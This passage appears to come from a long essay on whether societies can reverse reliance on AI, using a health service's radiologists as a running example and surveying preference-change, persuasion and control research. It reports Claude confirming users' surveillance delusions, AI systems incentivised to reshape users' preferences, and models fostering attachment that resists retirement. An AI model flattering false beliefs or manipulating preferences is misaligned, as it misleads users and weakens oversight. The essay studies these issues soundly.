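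Expiry by default also gives power to whoever benefits from inaction. The American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not vote to renew it, although polls showed that most people wanted to keep it. If permission to use AI in hospitals expired by default, a small group of legislators could end that use by delaying a vote. If a safety rule for AI did, the companies it restrained would only have to wait. A legislature that wants to preserve its ability to reverse course should therefore put expiry dates on permissions more readily than on protections.

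Treaties need a compromise between reversibility and commitment, because an agreement that is easy to leave may not reassure anyone. Hohnerlein recounts that in 2015 Germany's constitutional court appealed to democratic reversibility when it ruled that parliament may pass a law that contradicts a treaty it approved earlier. But if the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would want to know that the other could not withdraw overnight. A fixed term with a long notice period would let later governments change course while giving the other side time to respond.

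For the health service, the length of a permission matters more than the principle that it should expire. In the earlier example, the service loses a tenth of its 3,000 radiologists each year and passes the point of no return in the fourteenth year. A 19-year permission would expire when about 400 radiologists were left, and parliament would have to renew it because they could not handle the work. A five-year permission would allow earlier votes, but ministers could still renew it out of habit.

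Parliament could add a condition to the date, renewing the permission only if the service still had at least 1,300 radiologists. From that number, it would have about 770 left five years later, just above the 750 it needs to go back. The service would pass the first test with about 1,770 radiologists and fail the second, in its tenth year, with about 1,050. It would then have about three years to start training again before it fell below 750. Parliament could still delete the condition to save money, but its members would have to vote openly to give up the ability to go back, a choice that nobody offered the railway passengers of Ithaca.

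## What if people could reverse course but no longer want to?

Suppose the health service has kept enough radiologists to read its scans without AI, and parliament has the power to order a return to human readers. Ten years after the service adopts AI, a study finds that the AI misses a rare cancer, and the minister offers every patient a human reader. Almost everyone picks the AI, so the service keeps using it.

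The patients may have compared the two and judged the AI better, even with the missed cancers. Or they may have stopped wanting a human reader because they had assumed for years that they could not have one. The philosopher Jon Elster called this kind of wish an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides, without learning anything new about them, that they are sour. Or the technology may have created the wish to keep it. If patients have spent ten years asking a friendly chatbot about their scans, their trust in AI may come from those conversations and have little to do with how many tumours it finds.

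In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill counts cases like this as lock-in. He objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because that excludes a society whose rulers could change it but never will. In his most extreme example, a dictator rules people designed to support him and needs no surveillance, because nobody wants to rebel.

Many states that nobody regrets are locked in by this standard. Almost any parliament could vote to bring back slavery, but none is very likely to. An unused option is therefore worrying only if something went wrong in the way people came to reject it.

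### People who refused to go without

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flattering. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August, users protested. One student told the company's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI gave paying users the old model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in those first days. About 27 per cent described an attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work.

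Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Nearly 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two. Trust or a continuing relationship appeared in 37 per cent of those posts, the model's style and the quality of its answers in 31 per cent, users' rights in 29 per cent and the lack of an equal substitute in 28 per cent. Few posts were mainly about switching to something else. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to classify the posts.

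OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It also said that newer models now offered this warmth and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates demand because most users did not pay for ChatGPT and could not choose the old model. Posting peaked that month, but this time the protest did not bring the model back.

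These users wanted to undo a change, so they are poor evidence that people stop caring about reversal, but better evidence that a regulator would struggle to withdraw a model people love. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. If a regulator withdrew a model because it fostered unhealthy attachment, the people most at risk would probably be among the loudest opponents. But the paper goes too far in suggesting that the protest was grief and not a rational assessment of what users had lost. Someone can miss a model and also be right that the new one suits her work less well.

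The software developers who held back tasks from METR's experiment had a more practical motive. METR (2026) attributes their reluctance mainly to the time they expected AI to save them, and partly to a pay cut from $150 an hour in its first study to $50 in its second. METR thinks the reluctance affected a minority of the second study's 57 developers and a minority of their tasks. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

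Developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them. Those in METR's first study, in early 2025, took 19 per cent longer with AI but estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Ten of them returned for the second study and took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. They seem to have liked AI before it saved them time, and the tools may since have improved enough to justify their opinion.

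People who refuse to give up a technology alone may still be willing to give it up together. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. A developer whose rivals all use AI might similarly turn down METR's $50 an hour and still vote for a rule restricting AI use for everyone.

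### Can AI create the wish for more AI?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The effect held regardless of which partner people had first wanted.

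Shi and colleagues conclude that such choices are path-dependent and gradually steer people away from human connection. Their short experiments are weak evidence for the second claim. About two thirds of the participants had already chosen AI before the chat, so most of the gap came from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to choose one. On average, they found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected, so their shift towards people looks like learning.

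Their longer study supports the conclusion better. With OpenAI's help, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Preferences moved towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. A patient who discusses her health with a chatbot for years is in a similar position, and she might never have the five minutes with a stranger that would shift her preference back towards people.

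Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that ordinary use of AI was disempowering people. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate or that her value judgements and actions do not reflect her own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

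Researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some, for example, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that they were under surveillance. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

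In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and there were signs of harm, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted. But it was above average where users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. A health service that relied on patient satisfaction could likewise miss harm that patients had not noticed. The researchers saw only single conversations with one company's models, so they could not tell how long these beliefs lasted.

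Experiments give some idea of how long AI's influence on people's views lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters, could change British people's views on policy. Among the 2,782 people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A larger share of the effect remained after one month in an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which GPT-4o kept between 36 and 42 per cent.

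The effect of one conversation fades, but patients would have many. If a monthly conversation moved a patient's opinion by 10 points and 40 per cent of any shift survived until the next month, the shift would settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and about 7 just before the next. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up like this.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that did not fade over two weeks. Its 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a participant had rated above 5, and the average rating for these fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and 6.8 two weeks later. It argued for strictness on acts rated below 5. The result is hard to interpret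 because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, though Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this out. The acts participants did not discuss in moral terms are a weak control, since their ratings started near the middle, at about 5.6, and had little room to drift.

### Should earlier or later preferences count?

If AI has changed what people want, asking them whether to reverse course may only measure its influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob. An AI system can show him a conspiracy theory or do nothing, which scores 0. Bob rates seeing one at −100 now, but will rate it at +100 once he believes in them. If each occasion counts according to how Bob feels at the time, showing him three theories is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should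 turn him into a believer. If only his initial preferences count, it should leave him alone. But if Bob had started as a believer, the same rule would require the system to keep him one.

The numbers alone are not enough to settle the question. If the AI introduced Bob to classical music instead, with the same scores, many people would think it had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI should serve. Each rule either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the AI could often do nothing.

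The health service faces the same choice. Suppose keeping radiologists available to read scans costs £6 a scan. Patients in the first year would have paid £12 for this on average, but those in the tenth year would pay only £3. Keeping the radiologists is therefore worth the money by the early patients' standards but not by the later patients'.

A common proposal is to ask what people would want if they were better informed. This works if the later patients wrongly believe that the AI misses nothing, because the service can tell them about the rare cancer and ask again. It does not help with a patient who knows the figures and has come to care more about quick results than about talking to a doctor. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls informed preferences a partial solution because they leave open what to do when a person's values really change. Somebody also has to decide which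 version of a person's wishes is the improved one. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that this depends on what people want their own preferences to be, and AI could change that too.

Another proposal is to trust people who have tried both options, as John Stuart Mill recommended in the 1860s for deciding which of two pleasures is better. The service could have a doctor read some of a patient's scans and AI read the others. But by the tenth year in the earlier example, AI finds 97 tumours in 100 and doctors find 80, so patients would be comparing a mature system with a neglected one. Trying a doctor's reading also wouldn't show them what it is like to live in a country where radiology is still thriving. The order of the trials may also matter, since Shi and colleagues' participants tended to favour the partner they had just talked to. To test this, the service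 could have half its patients start with doctors and half with AI. If both groups ended up with the same preference, it would probably reflect the readings themselves, but if they still disagreed, habit would be a better explanation.

The service could also consult people who have never used the AI. Patients who refused it would be a poor choice because they probably distrusted it from the start, so the service would have to choose a region at random and keep human readers there. People in that region would not have been influenced by AI scan-reading, though their own chatbots could still influence their opinions. But people who have never used something may undervalue it. Getting an independent opinion this way would also do serious harm, because by the tenth year doctors in that region would be missing far more tumours than the AI.

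None of these tests can show whose values are right, but a minister doesn't always need to know that. First-year and tenth-year patients would surely both want fewer missed tumours and honest figures on how many are missed. If the AI did worse than doctors on those measures, there would be a case for going back to doctors without choosing between the two groups' values.

### How to recognise learning

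People often don't want to go back because they have learned something. Surgeons began to use ether in 1846, and within a few years few patients would have agreed to an amputation without an anaesthetic. Expectations of surgery had changed, but patients in 1845 already wanted less pain, so anaesthesia succeeded by the earlier standards too. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity but only about one in ten farms did, and farmers formed cooperatives to build power lines. They wanted electricity before they had it, so using it cannot have created the desire.

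By the 1950s, it would have been extremely hard for those farmers to go back, and almost none of them wanted to. Depending on something does not make it a mistake to prefer it. Patients who prefer AI because it finds more tumours are probably like the farmers.

By contrast, a survey of smokers in four countries, published in 2004, found that about nine in ten said they would not start smoking if they could live their lives again. Many of them went on smoking, so their behaviour alone would have given a false picture of what they wanted.

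The table lists what we might expect to see if patients had learned that AI was better, had adapted to having no alternative, or had a wish that the AI itself created.

| Test | Learning | Adaptation | AI-shaped wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI starts to miss more tumours | Support falls | Little change | Little change |
| Patients get a credible offer of a good human service | Most still prefer AI | Interest in doctors returns | Most still prefer AI |
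| Patients spend months without the AI | They still prefer it | They may rediscover what they gave up | The wish fades |
| People who never used the AI see its results | Most want it | Opinions vary | Few want it |

In practice, these causes can overlap, so the results would rarely be this clear. The first test is probably the easiest to run, because researchers can compare patients' support across regions where the AI performs differently. It also applies to the minister's offer. If patients chose the AI despite the rare cancer because it found more tumours overall, they should change their minds if it no longer did.

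Asking people whether they have learned something is much less reliable. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people's attitudes moved most in the conditions where they reported learning most, but their behaviour did not follow the same pattern. Knowing that a change has lasted doesn't help much either. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that talking with AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that this effect had not weakened after two weeks. The same was true of the shifts in moral judgement that Teng and colleagues deliberately produced with a chatbot.

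Some tests need a record of what people wanted before. No such record will exist for patients born after the AI arrived, and MacAskill's designed population never had any earlier wishes. Before it installs the system, the health service could ask patients what they value in a scan and why, then put the same questions to new patients every year. The survey would cost little, but the first round could not be done after the system was installed.

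## Is keeping options open neutral between values?

Nobody could tell the health minister whether her first-year or her tenth-year patients had the better values. She may hope to avoid the question by keeping enough radiologists for the service to go back to them if patients ask. Patients could then change their minds in either direction without her having to decide whose view of medicine was right. Critics answer that keeping options open is itself a value, and that it appeals most to people who like having a choice and can afford it.

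### The case for deciding later

Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that because people do not yet know which outcomes for humanity would be best, they should protect, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a plan based on a similar idea in *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security?*, which summarises part of the book, lists the plan's three stages: make the risk of a permanent catastrophe very low, reflect on what humanity should want, then pursue it. Ord calls the second stage the Long Reflection, and in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection* he imagines humanity having "room to breathe" before it chooses.

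In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the broader term "viatopia" for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The Long Reflection is one form it could take. His practical proposals for Forethought include the expiry dates and limits on claiming space resources described earlier, as well as buying military AI from several suppliers so that no leader can use it to seize power.

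MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who does not know what she wants to do in life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. But a girl who gets a general education until she is 18 can still become a lawyer or an engineer, while she has probably lost the chance to be a ballet dancer, because dancers start serious training as children. Anyone who calls school the open choice has already judged that the careers it preserves are more numerous, or matter more, than the ones it closes.

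### Counting the options

A judge who wanted to avoid saying which careers matter could simply count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, without considering which options people prefer. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, sets out their three axioms:

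- Any two sets with a single option give equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them gives more freedom.

Each axiom looks harmless, but Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, which is to count the options.

Suppose patients can have a scan read by a doctor or by AI systems A, B and C, which are nearly identical. By the first axiom, {doctor} and {A} give equal freedom. By the third, they remain equal when B is added to each, so a choice between a doctor and a machine gives no more freedom than a choice between two similar machines. By the second axiom, {B, C} gives more freedom than {B}. Adding A to each preserves that ranking, so {A, B, C} gives more freedom than {A, B}, and therefore more than {doctor, B}. By these axioms, a government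 that closed its radiology schools and licensed two more AI systems could increase patients' freedom, even though they could no longer choose a doctor.

Pattanaik and Xu did not accept it, and regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result. They thought the third axiom was at fault, since a red car adds more choice for someone who has only a train than for someone who already has a blue car.

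### Which options are different enough to count?

The natural fix is to measure how much the options differ, but economists have found this hard. One proposal is to measure only the difference between the two most different options in a set. On that measure, people who may express only extreme left-wing and extreme right-wing opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested grouping similar options and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus would then offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

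He also proved that a more flexible approach can contradict itself. This happens if the freedom that a new option adds depends on its distance from the nearest option already in the set. For example, among holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, one week alone and four weeks alone give equal freedom. Three weeks is further from one than from four, so adding it to each makes {1, 3} give more freedom than {3, 4}. Two weeks is one week away from the nearest holiday in either set, so adding it to both keeps the order the same, and {1, 2, 3} gives more freedom than {2, 3, 4}. But if we add two weeks first and three weeks second, the same reasoning makes {2, 3, 4} give more freedom than {1, 2, 3}. Measuring from the furthest option instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees mentions other theories of diversity that avoid the problem.

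Even with a consistent measure, somebody would have to decide what makes two options similar. Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, discusses an example about careers. Most people would say that someone who can become a poet or a baseball pitcher has a wider choice than someone who can become a pitcher or a shortstop, another baseball position. If we sorted jobs by their first letter, poet and pitcher would count as similar. Nobody sorts them that way, because a job's first letter doesn't affect anything people want from it.

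The health service has to make the same sort of judgement. A patient who cares only about how many tumours a reading finds will see little difference between a doctor and an equally accurate AI, and will think it wasteful to pay for both. The difference matters a great deal to a patient who wants to talk to whoever judged her scan. Anyone who says that a society must keep the ability to go back to doctors, but worries less about being able to go back to last year's AI supplier, partly sides with the second patient.

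Garnett thinks this is a fairly mild way of taking sides, because people can agree on which options are different even when they disagree completely about which are good. For example, people on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree that a choice between contraception and abortion is wider than a choice between two packets of contraceptives.

### Is freedom worth having for its own sake?

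The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks freedom has a value that does not depend on the value of the particular things people are free to do. He calls this its non-specific value in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021). If he is right, a society that can no longer read its own scans has lost something even if it would never have had a good reason to read them. He also concludes that people must be able to measure how much freedom someone has without first ranking her options, and he proposes measuring it by the extent of the physical changes she could make to the world.

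The physical measure captures variety poorly. In Garnett's example, a list of fifty different wines offers more choice than a list of fifty Merlots, although drinking any of the hundred bottles has much the same physical effects. A hospital's choice between a doctor's reading and an AI's might also barely register, since both end as a report on a screen.

The economist Robert Sugden objected more generally that nobody can measure freedom neutrally, because any measure adopts some viewpoint, such as a physicist's rather than an artist's. Carter replies that he may have ethical reasons for choosing a physical measure as long as the measure itself does not rank the things people might do. This is a fair defence of measuring freedom, but in making it Carter grants that the reason for measuring freedom comes from a value.

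*The importance of liberty is not in its value* rejects Carter's starting point and argues that freedom makes valuable actions possible but adds no value of its own. On this view, the radiologists are worth their pay only if going back might one day be a good idea.

People who disagree about this can still agree that they might be wrong, which is the first of Garnett's five reasons for a state to be neutral. The others are testing beliefs, learning from other people's experiments, living by one's own judgement, and not forcing on others what they could reasonably reject. Someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel should still want an alternative in case she is mistaken, and a train is a better backup than a red car. Similarly, if an AI system misses a rare cancer, a second system trained on similar scans may well miss it too, so a doctor is a better backup.

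Garnett concludes that a ranking of options should combine their value, their variety and their number. The weight given to variety and number depends on how seriously people take their own fallibility and on the strength of the other four reasons. This ranking is not strictly neutral between values, but a society that uses it can still preserve options that most of its members would not choose.

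### Who bears the cost of an open option?

Giving one person an option can take options from another. Suppose the health service spends £20 million a year to keep its radiologists in practice. The same money would pay for 400 nurses at £50,000 each, and the patients they would have visited at home have to go without. Hillel Steiner holds that one person's gain in freedom is always another's loss, so the total freedom in a group can never rise or fall. Carter replies that the total can change with how property rights work, how scarce resources are and how willing people are to cooperate. His reply seems right, but the patients who lose the nurses still lose options.

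Freezing AI would raise the same problem on a much larger scale, because some possible futures depend on further progress in AI, such as one with cures that human researchers would never find. Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential. A permanent freeze might therefore be the kind of mistake that people who want to keep options open are trying to avoid.

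MacAskill's solution is a short, renewable pause. The leading country might stop frontier development for one month, then extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. They could make each decision with the latest information and advice from better AI. One reader replied that people who want faster progress will worry that the first month will lead to an indefinite pause. They have a point, because the pause's length depends almost entirely on how easily it is renewed. If each monthly renewal has a 95 per cent chance of passing, the pause has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting through 60 renewals, or roughly five years. At 99 per cent, the chance is 55 per cent.

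Waiting also suits some people better than others. Forethought is optimistic about slowing AI because political leaders in both the United States and China already hold power and would probably not want to risk a new world order. People whom the present order treats badly might be suspicious of slowing AI for the same reason. A patient with two years to live can't wait for a long reflection, and a country that never had enough radiologists has no adequate human service to preserve.

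These complaints apply much more strongly to a pause than to reversal capacity in general. The health service can let AI read every scan today and still pay doctors to keep up their skills, so no patient has to wait for a better reading. The country without radiologists can adopt AI at once and train a few doctors alongside it. Haste is not neutral either, because it favours whoever owns the technology.

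### Doors that people want to keep shut

Some good things are possible only when people cannot easily go back on their commitments. A bank would not lend someone the money for a house if she could change her mind about repaying it. A ban on slavery that a bare majority could lift next year would give little security to the people whom that majority might enslave.

A defender of open options can accept the mortgage, because the borrower gives up one option to get another that she wants more. They can also accept laws that protect elections. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. Slavery is a harder case. Abolition gave the enslaved far more options than it took from their owners, but nearly everyone would still oppose slavery if a philosopher proved that abolition removed more options than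 it created, so their objection does not depend on counting options.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits its members to pursue nuclear disarmament, and in 2000 they agreed that a "principle of irreversibility" should apply to it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a spectrum that runs from dismantling warheads but keeping the parts, to giving up every means of making warheads, to closing nuclear power stations as well. None of these steps makes rearmament impossible for a state determined to rearm whatever the time and cost. Ritchie therefore distinguishes "total" irreversibility, which no state can reach, from "adequate" irreversibility, which reduces a state's capacity and wish to rearm.

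Ritchie treats a weapons programme as a system of people, materials, institutions and beliefs that decays unless somebody maintains it. Part of disarming is letting the practical knowledge fade as experts leave. The health service's ability to read scans fades in the same way. Ritchie welcomes this loss among weapons designers because it makes going back slow and expensive, and a health minister should worry about it among radiologists for the same reason. Counting the options that each loss closes would not show which loss to welcome.

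Supporters of disarmament can reply that a nuclear war would close far more options than disarmament does. But supporters of deterrence believe that nuclear weapons prevent such a war, so they can use the same argument for keeping them.

### Who guards the choice?

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different problem in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill argues that competition between societies favours the values that win wars and attract people, whether or not they are good. He suggests delaying irreversible steps, perhaps for centuries of reflection, and using international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to enforce this could itself freeze humanity's values. He also suspects that many supporters of such rules believe they already know the best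 values and fear those values would lose in open competition, though he thinks MacAskill is less sure which values are best.

Neither competition nor deliberation is neutral, because competition favours values that help a society grow and fight, while deliberation favours values that people can defend in argument. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much, and if he is right, a long reflection might mostly preserve the opinions of whoever organised it.

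Forethought's later proposals partly answer the objection. MacAskill warns that a single leading AI project could become an autocracy, and he favours dividing power among several companies or a coalition of democracies, or building AI through a fully global project. But the more widely power is divided, the easier it is for one holder to end everybody's reflection by racing ahead. His idea of a one-month world convention also runs into Hanson's difficulty. The convention could adopt a constitution for a year, then negotiate a longer-lasting one, and so on, but as one reader pointed out, a series of ever longer-lasting constitutions is itself a gradual lock-in.

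### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

A defender of neutrality might fall back on a more modest aim that almost everyone shares, which is to avoid destroying humanity's future. Bostrom proposed such a rule, Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

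In their main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable. They split the effect of an action into two parts:

change in value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

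Suppose a world government would raise the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 100%, but would lower the value of a future without catastrophe from 100 to 95. If catastrophe has a value of 0, the expected value of the future falls from 99 to 95. Maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, still recommends the world government.

The answer depends on the 5 per cent loss. The government would be worth having if the loss were half a per cent, and the two courses would be equally good at 1 per cent. Someone who values order highly might see no loss at all. So even people who all want to avoid extinction have to compare their other values before they can agree on a policy.

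Comparing the value of different futures would be unnecessary if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, since only avoiding the worthless ones would matter. Bostrom suggested that many civilisations which survive in reasonable shape might drift towards the best future. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care, and groups with different values might divide up space among themselves.

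Some critics think too much has been made of Maxipok, which Bostrom offered as a rule of thumb. One argues that most forms of lock-in would destroy so much of the future's value that they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another points out that the United States, China and Russia would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values, or even which way of making decisions, to make permanent.

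The best reason to prefer a thin aim is that rivals can agree on it. This reason also applies to MacAskill and Assadi's own proposals, which would either delay lock-in or improve it. Rivals can support a delay without agreeing on what should follow. But improving lock-in includes putting "responsible, humble and morally-motivated actors" in charge of designing the institutions, and rivals would disagree about who those people were.

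### Neutral among people who may be wrong

Garnett notes that a policy can be neutral in its effects, its aims or its justification. Reversal capacity cannot be neutral in its effects, because it costs money, preserves some arrangements and not others, and benefits patients who prefer doctors more than those who prefer nurses.

The justification for keeping options open can be neutral to a degree. Citizens who trust AI and citizens who want a human doctor can both accept the reason "we may be wrong about this," but not "human doctors are better." The appeal to uncertainty doesn't persuade people who are certain, however. A religious community that is sure no machine should ever judge the sick gains nothing from an option to use one, and an enthusiast who is sure that AI will always be better sees only the expense of keeping radiologists.

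People are also certain about some questions and not others. Few of those who would pay to keep human doctors available would pay anything to keep slavery available, because they are sure slavery is wrong. So keeping options open is neutral only among people who accept that they may be mistaken, and only on the questions where they accept it. Most patients who prefer the AI could probably name a rate of missed tumours that would change their minds, which gives them a reason to help pay for human doctors. A patient who would keep the AI however many tumours it missed has no such reason. If he is outvoted and has to pay anyway, the majority has put its own values ahead of his.

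## Can a society be in control without being able to go back?

A patient who would keep using an AI to read his scans however many tumours it missed may feel that he is in control. He gets his result by Friday, as he wanted, and has never wanted the option of going back to a radiologist. If he is right, a country full of patients like him could let its last radiologist retire and still be in control of its health service.

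*Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the most developed account of control that would support him. Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw. A farmer who cannot cook goes hungry however good his harvest, so Chin and colleagues focus more on whether people get what they want than on whether they can direct a machine, and they do not require people to have direct control over AI systems.

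They argue that anyone in control, whether a person, an organisation or a whole society, needs four things. For the health service, these would be:

- the ability to set goals for its scans, and to change them when they fail or no longer make sense
- a working control loop, in which the service notices missed tumours, decides what to do and then does it
- enough capacity to cope with whatever happens, such as a surge in patients or a supplier's bankruptcy, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety"
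- suppliers, managers and staff whose own goals do not work against the goals of the service

A health service with no radiologists could have all four. It could buy readings from two competing AI suppliers, check them against the cancers later found in patients, and write contracts that let it change what the AI looks for.

### Resetting goals and recovering from failure

Reversal matters in this account mainly because plans fail. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport. She can keep some of what she wanted by changing her route, booking a later flight or calling off the trip, but she may lose the whole holiday if she insists on the original plan. They argue that no complex system avoids every failure, so people should aim for failures they can recover from. They advise organisations to give AI more responsibility in small, reversible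 steps, to reduce its role if it does worse than what it replaced, and to keep a fallback plan.

But recovering often means going forward. An aircraft crossing an ocean passes a point of no return, after which it lacks the fuel to fly back to where it took off. The pilot is still in control, because she can land at an airport ahead. Similarly, a health service that could never go back to doctors might recover from a bad AI system by switching to a better one.

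However, a society can meet the goal-setting definition by wanting less. Chin and colleagues express the definition as a test, which someone passes if she sets only plausible goals and has a system that can reliably achieve each of them. Suppose that in the first year patients want accurate readings and a doctor who can explain them from her own judgement. By the twentieth year hardly any such doctors are left, and nobody sets the goal of having one any more. The society passes the test in both years, because the service can reliably achieve every goal people set.

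Chin and colleagues could call this a partial loss of control, since they recognise that people can become unable to set goals in one area and that goals can drift. But to see the loss, they would have to compare the goals the service sets now with those it could once have set. Asking whether the service could go back to doctors already involves that comparison.

### Farming, electricity and AI

No society could practically give up farming. The world probably had between 1 and 10 million people before farming began and now has more than 8 billion, so nearly everyone would starve without it. A rich country that gave up electricity would lose its water supply and most of its hospital care within days. These societies lost the ability to go back long ago, but few people would say that they lost control as a result.

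A defender of reversal capacity can reply that people still steer both technologies. Britain gave up coal without giving up electricity. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. People still have refrigerators, which now use different chemicals.

This reply works because redirecting is part of reversal capacity, but it is a large concession. If a society can be in control of electricity even though it can't do without it, then control requires the ability to change direction, and being able to go back is essential only when none of the ways forward is good enough.

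Another reply is that wheat and electric current have no interests or judgement of their own, so they cannot advise a minister on policy or notice that she plans to replace them. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that earlier weapons changed what commanders could do in war, while AI also affects what they decide to do. A society that depends on a tool still has people to steer it, but one that depends on AI to make its decisions may have to ask the AI whether to stop relying on it.

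How much this difference matters depends on the AI's job. A system that only marks shadows on scans is fairly similar to electricity, and the health service might need only a second supplier and an independent check on the results. If the minister also relies on AI to tell her whether the scan-reading system is safe, she has a much stronger reason to keep people who could answer that question.

People may also have lost more control by taking up farming than the comparison suggests. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Against the Grain* (2017) that early states grew up around cereals because officials could easily see, measure and tax a grain harvest, and that rulers worked hard to stop farmers from leaving. Tax collectors could use people's dependence on wheat to serve their own interests, even though the wheat itself had none. A company that owned the only good scan-reading AI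 could use a country's dependence in the same way.

### A switch that costs too much to use

Suppose a society has kept only the power to stop. The minister can switch the AI off, but she does not know how well it works and has nothing acceptable to replace it with. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop or limit the system. Beyond her legal authority, the minister has little of this.

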